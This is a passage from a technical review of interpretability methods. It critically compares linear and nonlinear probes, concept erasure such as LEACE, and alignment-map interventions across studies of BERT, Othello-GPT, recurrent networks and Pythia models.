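| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 2.6 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 4.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 3.2 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 8.4 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 2.8 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

All six gains in attachment score are statistically significant, and White and colleagues infer that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (Pal and Pawar, 2024) simplified the design and also found that the RBF probe was more effective than the linear one on BERT.

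The formula for the RBF distance undermines this inference. Write D for ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖², the linear probe's squared distance. The RBF probe's squared distance is 2 − 2exp(−D/(2σ²)), which rises whenever D does. With σ = 1, for example, values of 1, 4 and 9 for D become 0.79, 1.73 and 1.98. Two probes with the same B therefore rank all pairs of words by distance in the same order. Prim's algorithm and the rank correlation depend only on that order, so a linear probe with the same B recovers the same tree from BERT as the RBF probe and gets the same correlation.

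The gains must therefore come from training, which led the two probes to different matrices. A likely reason is the one White and colleagues give for why the RBF probe does better on attachments than on rank correlation. Its squared distance can't exceed 2, and its gradient shrinks as words move apart. Training then hardly distinguishes words three steps apart from words ten steps apart, so it mainly separates neighbours from everything else, which is what the attachment score measures. A linear probe trained with a loss that ignores long distances might do equally well.

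A second reason may be that White and colleagues trained their baseline using the original distance without the square, which is how they write it. A baseline trained that way could not fit even the tree for "She gave him flowers" exactly.

The polynomial and sigmoid kernels can change the order of the distances, so they are a better test of nonlinearity. The polynomial kernel did better than the linear probe in English and Tamil but worse in the other four languages. The sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in all six, by 4 to 24 points.

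White and colleagues attribute the RBF kernel's success to its resemblance to attention, but this resemblance gives no reason to prefer either probe over the other. If the projected vectors have length one, the kernel is proportional to exp((Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ)/σ²), which has the same form as an attention head's weight before normalisation. The linear probe's squared distance is then 2 − 2(Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ), which depends on the same dot product.

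### Reading an Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found a much larger gap between linear and nonlinear probes. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT has eight layers with 512 activations each. It received only lists of moves and had to predict a legal next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

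Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's vector whether each tile was black, white or empty. They repeated this on a network trained on championship games and on one with random weights. These are the probes' error rates, in per cent:

| Network | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Linear | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
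| Random weights | MLP | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Championship games | Linear | 24.2 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Championship games | MLP | 12.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Random legal games | Linear | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Random legal games | MLP | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The MLP's success depends on the network's training. On a network with random weights, it does barely better than the linear probe, so it can't recover the board from a scrambled record of the moves. On the network trained on random legal games, its error falls to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board and that this representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

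The linear probes on both trained networks had error rates between 20.4% and 24.3%, which is what one would expect if they picked up where the discs were but little about their colour. A probe that always outputs "empty" is wrong on about 47% of tiles, so about 47% of tiles hold a disc. A probe that identified every occupied tile but guessed the colour of each disc would be wrong on half of those, or about 23.5% of all tiles.

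Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the board state that the MLP probe decodes. They chose a new state for one tile, then used gradient descent to change the network's vector until the probe's output matched the altered board. They changed the vector for the latest move, first at one layer and then at each later layer, because those layers otherwise restored the old board from earlier information.

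The researchers scored the result by comparing the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrong moves. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12 with it on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that it can't. The network was therefore using the information that the probe had found.

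### Mine and yours instead of black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that linear probes can read Othello-GPT's board after all, if the labels describe each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. Black discs count as "mine" and white discs as "yours" on odd-numbered steps, and the labels swap on even-numbered steps. The researchers trained one linear probe per layer, and the probes converged after about 100,000 training samples. They also edited individual tiles in the network's representation, and the network then predicted moves that had become legal on the edited board.

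This explains the earlier failure. For an occupied tile, let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be +1 on odd steps and −1 on even steps. Then

colour = mt,

where +1 means black and −1 means white. Colour is the XOR of "mine" and whose turn it is (up to a swap of labels), so only the MLP probe could compute it from the two separate features.

Othello-GPT does not need the product. The network always predicts the move of the player whose turn is next, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", so one set of weights can serve both. Black and white are natural labels for someone watching the game.

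*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compares linear probes on the old and new labels at each layer of a similar network and also finds that the network encodes the board linearly. The linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

The new labels also explain Li and colleagues' interventions. To change a disc's colour without changing whose turn it is, the edit has to flip m. Gradient descent on the MLP probe can do this by moving the vector along the "mine" direction, forwards on one player's turns and backwards on the other's. The interventions worked because the network uses its encoding of the board, but their success did not show that the encoding was nonlinear.

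### Features that need several directions

A feature can take up more than one dimension and still be easy for a linear probe to read. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) looks for features with several dimensions that do not break down into simpler ones. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. It finds that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days or months, for example to find the day two days after Monday.

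Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle in the plane of two perpendicular directions u and v. Day k has the angle θₖ = 360°·k/7 and the vector

h = cos θₖ u + sin θₖ v.

No single direction can represent this circle, because a number that rises steadily from Monday to Sunday can't also place Sunday next to Monday. A linear probe can still identify every day if each day's weight vector equals its position on the circle. The correct day then scores 1, and the days before and after it score next highest, at cos 51.4° ≈ 0.62. This probe uses two directions, so it still works under a rank limit of two.

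Whether a linear probe succeeds therefore depends on the label. It can identify "weekend", because a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days. No straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because those days alternate with others around the circle.

The result of an addition is also out of reach until the network has computed it. If a and b are the angles of the two numbers to be added, the answer has the coordinates cos(a + b) and sin(a + b), and

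cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Both terms are products, but a linear probe on the two separate circles can only add their coordinates. If all pairs of numbers are equally common, neither number alone gives any information about the sum modulo 7, so logistic regression stays at chance, as it does on XOR.

The circle may be less simple than it looks. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that the models' circles represent time as continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, partly with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

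These prompts can help distinguish whether the ring itself represents continuous time or the network mixes two separate day vectors. A vector for something between two days might lie on the ring between them in the first case, but would lie inside the ring in the second. An equal mixture of neighbouring days would be at 90% of the ring's radius, which is hard to tell from the ring, but an equal mixture of days three apart would be at only 22%. The prompts cover separations of one, two and three days. A linear probe could name the day under either account, so its accuracy would not distinguish them.

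### Word forms in current language models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* is the largest recent comparison of linear and nonlinear probes on word-level grammar, covering six languages and 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. It trains a linear probe with weight decay and an MLP with 64 hidden units at each layer. The probes predict either a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, or its lexeme, the dictionary word behind forms such as "walk" and "walked". The table shows accuracy and selectivity, in per cent, halfway through several of the models.

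| Language and model | Task | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, BERT Base | Inflection | 97.7 | 55.6 | 98.3 | 41.6 |
| English, Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | 97.4 | 48.2 | 97.7 | 41.4 |
| English, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Inflection | 95.9 | 58.9 | 95.6 | 64.7 |
| English, BERT Base | Lexeme | 66.5 | 13.4 | 80.8 | 6.9 |
| English, Pythia 6.9B | Lexeme | 86.5 | 13.4 | 82.3 | 9.6 |
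| English, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Lexeme | 61.0 | 11.7 | 90.1 | 9.6 |
| Turkish, Qwen2.5 7B | Inflection | 88.9 | 47.2 | 90.2 | 42.2 |
| Turkish, Qwen2.5 7B | Lexeme | 87.8 | 0.3 | 63.9 | 12.8 |

Linear and MLP probes are nearly equally accurate on inflection. In most models and languages the linear probe is also at least as selective, as Hewitt and Liang found on ELMo. The researchers conclude that inflection stays linearly decodable throughout the models, while lexical identity becomes less linear with depth. The MLP is much more accurate on lexemes halfway through BERT and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which fits the claim about lexical identity. Pythia is an exception, because the linear probe is more accurate there.

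The researchers describe Turkish as an exception in which an MLP can extract additional selective signal beyond a linear readout. The accuracies suggest otherwise. On Turkish lexemes in Qwen2.5 7B, the MLP is 24 points less accurate than the linear probe on the real task. It is more selective only because it does even worse on the control task, with 51% against the linear probe's 88%. Such a result is no evidence of a nonlinear encoding. (The paper's running text also has linear accuracy on Turkish lexemes falling from 95% to 25% with depth, but its table of results shows no figure below 53%.)

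For predicting lexemes, the linear probe has more weights than the MLP. It needs about 12.3 million to choose among 3,000 lexemes from 4,096 activations. An MLP with 64 hidden units needs about 450,000, because it first reduces the activations to 64 numbers. Turkish also has the smallest data set, with about 21,000 words. The narrow hidden layer and the small sample may both have kept the MLP from learning either set of labels.

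Selectivity is also a weak measure for lexemes, because the real task closely resembles the control. Each word form has one random label in the control task and usually one lexeme in the real task. The Chinese data has 11,184 lexemes and 11,237 word forms, so almost every lexeme has only one form and both tasks amount to recognising a word. As expected, the linear probes' selectivity on Chinese lexemes is within about half a point of zero at every depth listed.

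Training problems can affect the comparison in either direction. At the first layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the MLP identified English inflections with 66.6% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe. The MLP's 64 hidden units are more than enough to carry the linear probe's scores for the eight kinds of inflection to the output, so the MLP could in principle have matched the linear probe.

The linear probe's weight decay was very weak. It was fixed at λ = 0.01 for every model, although the largest activations were around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama. With 40,000 training words, even a direction with a variance of 0.001 has s² = 40, so weight decay leaves 99.98% of its contribution. The comparison is therefore between a nearly unpenalised linear probe and a narrow MLP, and provides little evidence about the effect of stronger weight decay.

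### Tasks that are too easy to show a gap

Equal performance by linear and nonlinear probes can also mislead. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to identify the spatial relation. Linear probes were almost perfect and matched the MLPs, which the researchers took as support for the linear representation hypothesis. But each sentence names the relation, so a probe only has to recognise a word such as "above". The result does not show that the model would encode a relation linearly if it had to infer it.

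Many benchmark data sets leave little room for differences between methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study in sparse probing, lists scores for many classification data sets. On one, almost every score is 1.000 and the lowest is 0.991. On another, from the language benchmark GLUE, the scores range from 0.551 to 0.856. A new kind of probe can score near 1.000 on the first data set without improving on an ordinary baseline, so comparisons also need tasks like the second.

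### A higher score with the same conclusion

In some studies, the MLP scores higher without changing the researchers' conclusion. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a text describing someone who turns left or right several times in a room and sees an object after each turn. The model had to name the object in view after the last turn. Twenty student volunteers got every case right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also trained on images, averaged 49%, and LLaMA2-7B-chat averaged 19%.

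Linear probes could read the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy at most layers. They were much less accurate on the absolute orientation after the turn (0°, 90°, 180° or 270°). Accuracy on orientation was generally higher in Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in LLaMA2-7B-chat, and in Qwen it rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight. MLP probes raised accuracy in both models, but Qwen stayed ahead and its accuracy rose and fell at the same layers. Yang and colleagues therefore used linear probes in their main experiments.

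That reasoning works because their conclusions compare two models and different layers, but it would not support a claim about how much information about orientation the models represent, since the MLP may have computed some of the answer. On the first turn, for example, turning right by 90° or left by 270° gives an orientation of 90°, while turning left by 90° or right by 270° gives 270°. A probe that has only the direction and the angle must solve XOR to tell these orientations apart. Linear probes had already shown that both the direction and the angle are available, so an MLP could combine them even if the model never does.

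### Finding out what a gap means

Researchers can test for a badly chosen label by holding a suspected second variable constant, such as whose turn it is in Othello. On odd-numbered steps, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe trained only on those steps should be able to read colour. On even-numbered steps, the same probe should classify most black discs as white. Accuracy on discs well below chance would show that the label depends on a variable the researchers had left out. They could then relabel the data to account for that variable and train the linear probe on all the steps.

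To test whether an MLP probe computes the answer itself, researchers can first check whether linear probes can read the variables that determine the answer. Lee and Kondor's agreement experiment shows how far a probe can get by multiplying such variables. If linear probes can read them, researchers can then leave one combination out of the training data. For the first turn in the rotation task, they could train a probe to tell an orientation of 90° from one of 270° on three of the four combinations of turn direction and angle, then test it on left turns of 270°. If the model represents orientation itself linearly, a linear probe that found this representation should also work on the fourth combination. A probe that learned a rule for combining direction and angle has seen no examples of the fourth combination and may well get it wrong.

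Probing an untrained network is a weaker check on whether the probe computes the property itself. Li and colleagues' result on a random network showed that their MLP probe couldn't reconstruct the Othello board from just any mixture of the moves. It didn't rule out the probe doing some of the computation on the trained network, which represented whether each piece was "mine" and whose turn it was. The probe still had to multiply the two to get the piece's colour. Researchers can also test whether a linear probe can read the property at a later layer. If it can, the network has probably computed the property in between. If it can't at any layer, the network may not compute the property at all, or may do so only inside an MLP layer or an attention score.

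A gap between the two probes' scores can also come from how they were trained, as the RBF kernel shows. It helps to give both probes the same loss and tune their regularisation separately. When the nonlinear probe's output is an increasing function of the linear probe's, researchers can also copy the trained matrix from one probe to the other and compare the scores directly.

A nonlinear encoding is the hardest explanation to establish, because researchers must rule out the others. Li and colleagues used a random network as a control, found a gap of about 20 points between linear and nonlinear probes, and carried out successful interventions, yet the board was linearly readable once the labels were changed. Nobody can try every possible relabelling, so a persistent gap supports a nonlinear encoding without proving it. The case is stronger if researchers can describe the encoding and predict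 what happens when they change it, as they have done with the magnitude-based codes of some recurrent networks.

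## Interventions that test what the network uses

In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and two colleagues showed that probes can predict properties a network has no use for, by training networks on data in which a property never varied. To test whether a network uses a property, researchers intervene on the representation. They then have to decide which function of the vector to change, which again means choosing between linear and nonlinear functions.

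### Removing what a linear probe can read

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes a property from a network's vectors and measures how much worse the network then performs. The group trained a linear probe on BERT's vectors, projected the vectors onto the directions that the probe ignores, and repeated this until a new linear probe did no better than guessing. They compared the resulting drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much removing that property worsened BERT's word predictions.

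*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for such a removal to be complete. A property is linearly guarded if no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. This holds if and only if every class has the same mean vector.

One half of this result follows from the convexity of cross-entropy in the scores. A linear probe's average scores on class z are Wμ_z + b, where μ_z is the mean vector of the class. By convexity, the probe's average loss on the class is at least the loss at those average scores. If every class has the same mean μ, the average scores are Wμ + b for every class, so a probe that ignored its input and always gave these scores would do at least as well.

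For the other half, suppose the class means differ. With the weights at zero, the best constant guess gives each class z a probability equal to its share p_z of the data. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class z is −p_z(μ_z − μ), where μ is now the mean of all the vectors. This is nonzero for at least one class, so some small change in the weights lowers the loss.

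The XOR example satisfies the condition before anything is removed. With h = au + bv, the features agree at u + v and −u − v and differ at u − v and −u + v, and each pair has mean zero. Whether a and b agree is therefore already linearly guarded, which is why logistic regression learned zero weights. The guarantee applies to the loss but not the accuracy, since predicting agreement when a + b − 1 > 0 still gets three of the four cases right.

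How researchers remove a property affects what else they delete. In the earlier example, one activation is a + n and the other is n, where a is the property and n is independent noise. The best linear probe subtracts the second activation from the first. Projecting the vector onto the direction that this probe ignores replaces both activations with their average, a/2 + n, and another linear probe can still partly read a from that. A second projection sets both activations to zero, which deletes n as well as a. If the network used n for something else, its output would get worse even if it had never used a.

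LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) instead makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, that equalises the class means. In this example, it subtracts a from the first activation and leaves n in both. This reduces the damage to other information, but the network may still do worse because later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

### What a nonlinear reader recovers

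A network's later layers are nonlinear, so they may recover a property that no linear probe can. Suppose the network has computed the product ab and stores au + bv + (ab)w. The class means are now w and −w, and LEACE removes the third term. A linear probe can then no longer detect whether a and b agree, but an MLP probe with two hidden units can, and so could the network's next MLP layer. If the output stays the same after the removal, the network may not have used the product, or may have recomputed it from a and b.

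*LEACE* partly addresses this with concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at each layer in turn. If an MLP layer recomputes the product and writes it back into the vector, the next erasure removes it. Concept scrubbing can't remove a product that exists only inside an MLP layer's hidden units and affects the output from there.

Even a linear classifier can reveal a linearly guarded property if it has more than two classes. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2023), Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions the predictions of a two-class classifier cannot reveal the erased property, and they constructed cases with more classes in which the predictions do. In the XOR example, a linear classifier can distinguish all four combinations of a and b with the scores a + b, a − b, −a + b and −a − b. It picks the correct combination every time, so its answer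 reveals whether the two features agree.

In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to erase properties from representations so that nonlinear probes could not predict them either, using kernels as White and colleagues did for the structural probe. Probes that used the chosen kernel could no longer predict the property, but other kinds of nonlinear probe still could. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that fully erasing a nonlinearly encoded property was still an open problem. This is unsurprising for a lossless representation, because hiding a property from every probe would mean deleting part of the information in the input.

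Linear erasure can show that a network depends on information a linear probe can read, if the erasure changes the network's output more than a comparable removal of something else does. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the network does not use the property than a changed output is that it does.

### A code that stores position by magnitude

The clearest case of a network using a nonlinear code comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. A GRU carries a single vector from one step to the next, so after the last input token this vector has to hold the whole sequence.

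The group first guessed that each position had its own linear subspace. To test this, they froze the network and trained both a rotation of its vector and an assignment of each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then ran the network on two sequences and replaced the dimensions for some positions in the first vector with those from the second. If the guess was right, the network would repeat the first sequence with the second sequence's tokens in exactly those positions. They next guessed that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens in separate subspaces.

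The table shows how often each intervention worked, in per cent, for networks of different sizes.

| | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sequence, no intervention | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One subspace per token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
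| Token stored by magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Both linear interventions failed on the two smallest networks, although these networks could do the task. The search method was probably not at fault, because it succeeded on equally small networks that did not receive their own previous outputs as input.

Csordás and colleagues then looked at the networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the vector. In the network with 1,024 units, different groups of dimensions closed sharply at different times, so each group kept the token it had last let in. With 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each later token entered the same dimensions at a smaller scale. The researchers call this an onion representation, because one can find the tokens by peeling off one layer of magnitude after another.

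Suppose, for example, that a network stores the digits 2, 7 and 4 as the single number 0.274. A linear probe on this number can read the first digit, because each value of that digit corresponds to one interval. It can't read the second digit, because each value of that digit corresponds to ten separate intervals (for 7, these are 0.07 to 0.08, 0.17 to 0.18, and so on), and a linear probe can assign only one interval to each answer. Swapping the number for one from another sequence changes all three digits at once, but adding (3 − 7) × 0.01 changes only the 7 to a 3, giving 0.234.

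The intervention that worked follows the same principle. To replace token A with token B at position j, it adds

s_j(e_B − e_A),

where e_A and e_B are learned vectors for the two tokens and s_j is a learned scale that depends only on the position. In the terms of Zhang and McCoy's account, each token's content is multiplied by a position, but the position vectors all point the same way and differ only in length. They are not linearly independent, so no linear probe can isolate one position from the others as it could in their example.

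Even on the small networks, the magnitude intervention falls 10 to 12 points short of their accuracy on the task. The rows of the table also differ in difficulty, since the first linear intervention replaced each position with probability one half, while the other two changed one token at a time. Still, the linear interventions work at most 1% of the time and the magnitude intervention works more than 80% of the time, which is strong evidence for the nonlinear code.

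The evidence is less clear for the larger networks. The paper's introduction lists the 128-unit network among those that store the token at each position in a separate linear subspace, but the intervention based on that description worked on this network only 1% of the time. At 1,024 units, the linear interventions worked every time and the magnitude intervention worked 94% of the time. Both descriptions predict what the network does when someone changes its vector, so a successful intervention does not show that the network uses only one of these codes.

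### Alignment maps

Rotating a vector and swapping some of its dimensions is a special case of a general method for finding an algorithm inside a network. The method starts from a hypothesised algorithm with intermediate variables. An invertible function, called an alignment map φ, turns a layer's vector into new coordinates, some of which stand for each variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when φ is more powerful than a rotation.

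An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers apply φ to both vectors, copy the coordinates for one variable from the source to the base, apply the inverse of φ, and let the network continue from the result. They make the same swap in the algorithm. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of held-out swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Researchers usually freeze the network and train φ by gradient descent to make these answers match.

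A nonlinear map can score perfectly for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer's vector is (a, b), where each feature is +1 or −1, and the rest of the network outputs a, whatever b is. Suppose also that a researcher believes the network first computes n = ab, which records whether the features agree, and then outputs nb. This algorithm gives the same answers as the network, because nb = ab² = a.

One possible alignment map is φ(a, b) = (ab, b), which is its own inverse on these vectors. If the base is (+1, −1) and the source is (+1, +1), their new coordinates are (−1, −1) and (+1, +1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (+1, −1). φ maps this to (−1, −1) in the original coordinates, and the network outputs −1. The algorithm with n = +1 and b = −1 also outputs −1. The outputs also match for every other pair, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, even though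 the alignment map compares a with b and the network never does.

A rotation can't do this. When base and source share a but differ in b, the algorithm requires the output to flip. Swapping one rotated coordinate moves the first activation by at most 1, which can bring it from +1 to zero but not below zero. A researcher who restricted the map to rotations would correctly reject the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. For any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, some alignment map achieves a perfect match for all interchange interventions. They assume that:

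- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- every layer gives each input a different vector;
- at every layer, some vector leads to each possible output;
- the algorithm's variables fit into the network in the order in which it computes them;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption lets a sufficiently complex map recover the input, and with it the value of every variable in the algorithm, as in the argument that a powerful probe can learn any task. The third assumption ensures that some vector produces whatever answer the algorithm gives after a swap. The network has to solve the task because, without a swap, applying φ and then its inverse changes nothing, so the network gives its usual answer.

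Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second assumption. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model's output layer may make some tokens impossible to choose, but they cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could find one by training. They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the coordinates as they are, so with it they looked for variables in individual neurons. The linear map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The nonlinear map is a reversible neural network whose width and number of layers they could vary.

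Their first task gives a network two pairs of short vectors and asks whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. They trained an MLP with three layers of 16 units to over 99% accuracy. The main algorithm checks whether the vectors in each pair are equal and then compares the two results. With linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the two results. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared.

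The most complex of the nonlinear maps still exceeded 80% on the same MLP before it had any training. Simpler maps gradually improved too as training progressed.

For one hypothesised algorithm, accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. This algorithm copies the first input vector to a variable and computes the answer directly from there. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small, since the MLP's vectors seemed to contain the information. This limits how far the theorem applies in practice, because a map that exists in principle can be too complex for training to find.

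The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. After a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm chooses the name using one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly weighted models of every size. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

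The smaller models did worse after training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the models' vectors become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

They tracked the maps' scores throughout the largest model's training. The model started to learn the task at about step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every step, including before training, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model's accuracy rose, and came close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

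### Why interventions still need a limit on complexity

An alignment map is a trained function of the network's vectors. Like a powerful probe, it can compute a property that the network did not compute, but it can also write the result back in a form that changes the output. High interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore ambiguous in the same way as high probe accuracy. The problem is worst when researchers train the map to produce the expected outputs. An intervention that adds a fixed vector is much less able to do the computation itself.

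Linear maps can miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find any algorithm in almost any network. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between them the non-linear representation dilemma. They compare it with the dispute over probes, which they say the probing literature never settled, despite control tasks, the accuracy–complexity frontier and description length. They advise deciding case by case. Researchers who have reason to expect a linear encoding can use only linear maps, and others have to weigh accuracy against complexity.

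The results on the largest Pythia model seem to favour linear maps, because only their score followed the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but write that they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

Testing on new inputs can expose some of these false matches. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, since it needs complete information about the network and its vectors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on other inputs. In their main experiments, the learned maps worked on unseen test examples, even when the model was untrained. But when the test set contained different names from the training set, interchange-intervention accuracy on the test set was low.

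A random split into training and test data won't reveal this problem if the same names appear in both, just as it won't reveal that a probe has memorised word labels. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to such analyses, but they don't offer a standard for how different the test data should be.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They hold that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some invertible map, however complicated, gives perfect control over the algorithm's variables. But a complicated map may not provide a good explanation, because researchers usually want to predict what the network will do on inputs they have not tried.

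Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can judge whether the relation between two shapes is the same as the relation between two faces. If the child has learned a general method for comparing relations, it should also work for shapes and arrows, as long as the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. A map fitted only to shapes and faces might give perfect control on those inputs but not predict what happens with arrows. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a map is more likely to generalise if it uses a form of encoding native to the network. They see this as a possible reason to prefer linear maps, similar to the linear-readout argument, but expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of network and tasks.

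Geiger and colleagues are also reassured that Sutter's group struggled to learn the required maps, even with multi-layered reversible networks. The group did struggle with the algorithm that copies the first input vector. But the same kind of map was nearly perfect for the algorithm that compares the two pairs and for the name task, so the difficulty of training offers only partial protection.

### Nonlinear variables in language models

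How much the dilemma matters in practice depends on how often networks use nonlinear codes. Geiger and colleagues state that no pretrained large language model is known to encode a causal variable nonlinearly. A causal variable here is one that changes the model's output in the expected way when researchers intervene on it. They count the small recurrent networks as a real nonlinear case, but these networks learned only to repeat sequences. The circles for days and months need two dimensions, but a linear map can still find them.

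Sutter and colleagues call the evidence for nonlinear encodings strong, citing the recurrent networks, the circles and White and colleagues' RBF kernel probe. Only the recurrent networks clearly support the claim, since the kernel probe recovers no tree that a linear probe with the same matrix would miss. But Geiger and colleagues note that the many studies of causal variables in language models assume that linear maps can find them. Those studies would be unlikely to find a nonlinear variable, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence that none exists.

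*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) contains a possible counterexample. It studies function vectors, which make a language model perform a task when added to its residual stream. To make one, Nadaf averaged the model's vectors for prompts with 15 solved examples of a task and subtracted the average for prompts without examples. The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

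For each task and model, Nadaf also tried to read the answer from the unsteered model with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the vector at an earlier layer. Nadaf counted the logit lens as successful if the right token was among its top ten more than 10% of the time at the best layer, and steering as successful if it gave the right answer more than 10% of the time.

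| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf found more cases in which steering worked but the logit lens could not read the answer than cases of the expected pattern, in which the lens could read the answer but steering failed. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a function vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time (another table in the paper gives 66.5%), while the logit lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6%.

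Nadaf then trained MLP probes with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, along with control probes trained on shuffled answers. The MLP recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the clearest case, an instruction-tuned Gemma model had to name a word's first letter. The right letter was in the MLP's top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the logit lens. When the task was to name an object's colour, the MLP's top ten included the answer 82% to 88% of the time, but the control did at least as well because there are so few colours to choose from, so these scores don't show that the MLP recovered the answer.

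Nadaf concludes that the models encoded the information nonlinearly in these five cases, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the logit lens is only one linear map. A model may store the answer along a direction that its unembedding matrix doesn't pick up, and an ordinary linear probe could still find it. Nadaf also tried a learned correction to the logit lens, but it only rescaled and shifted each activation, and the next decoder tested was the MLP. Without a trained linear probe, the comparison can't distinguish a nonlinear code from a linear one that the logit lens misses.

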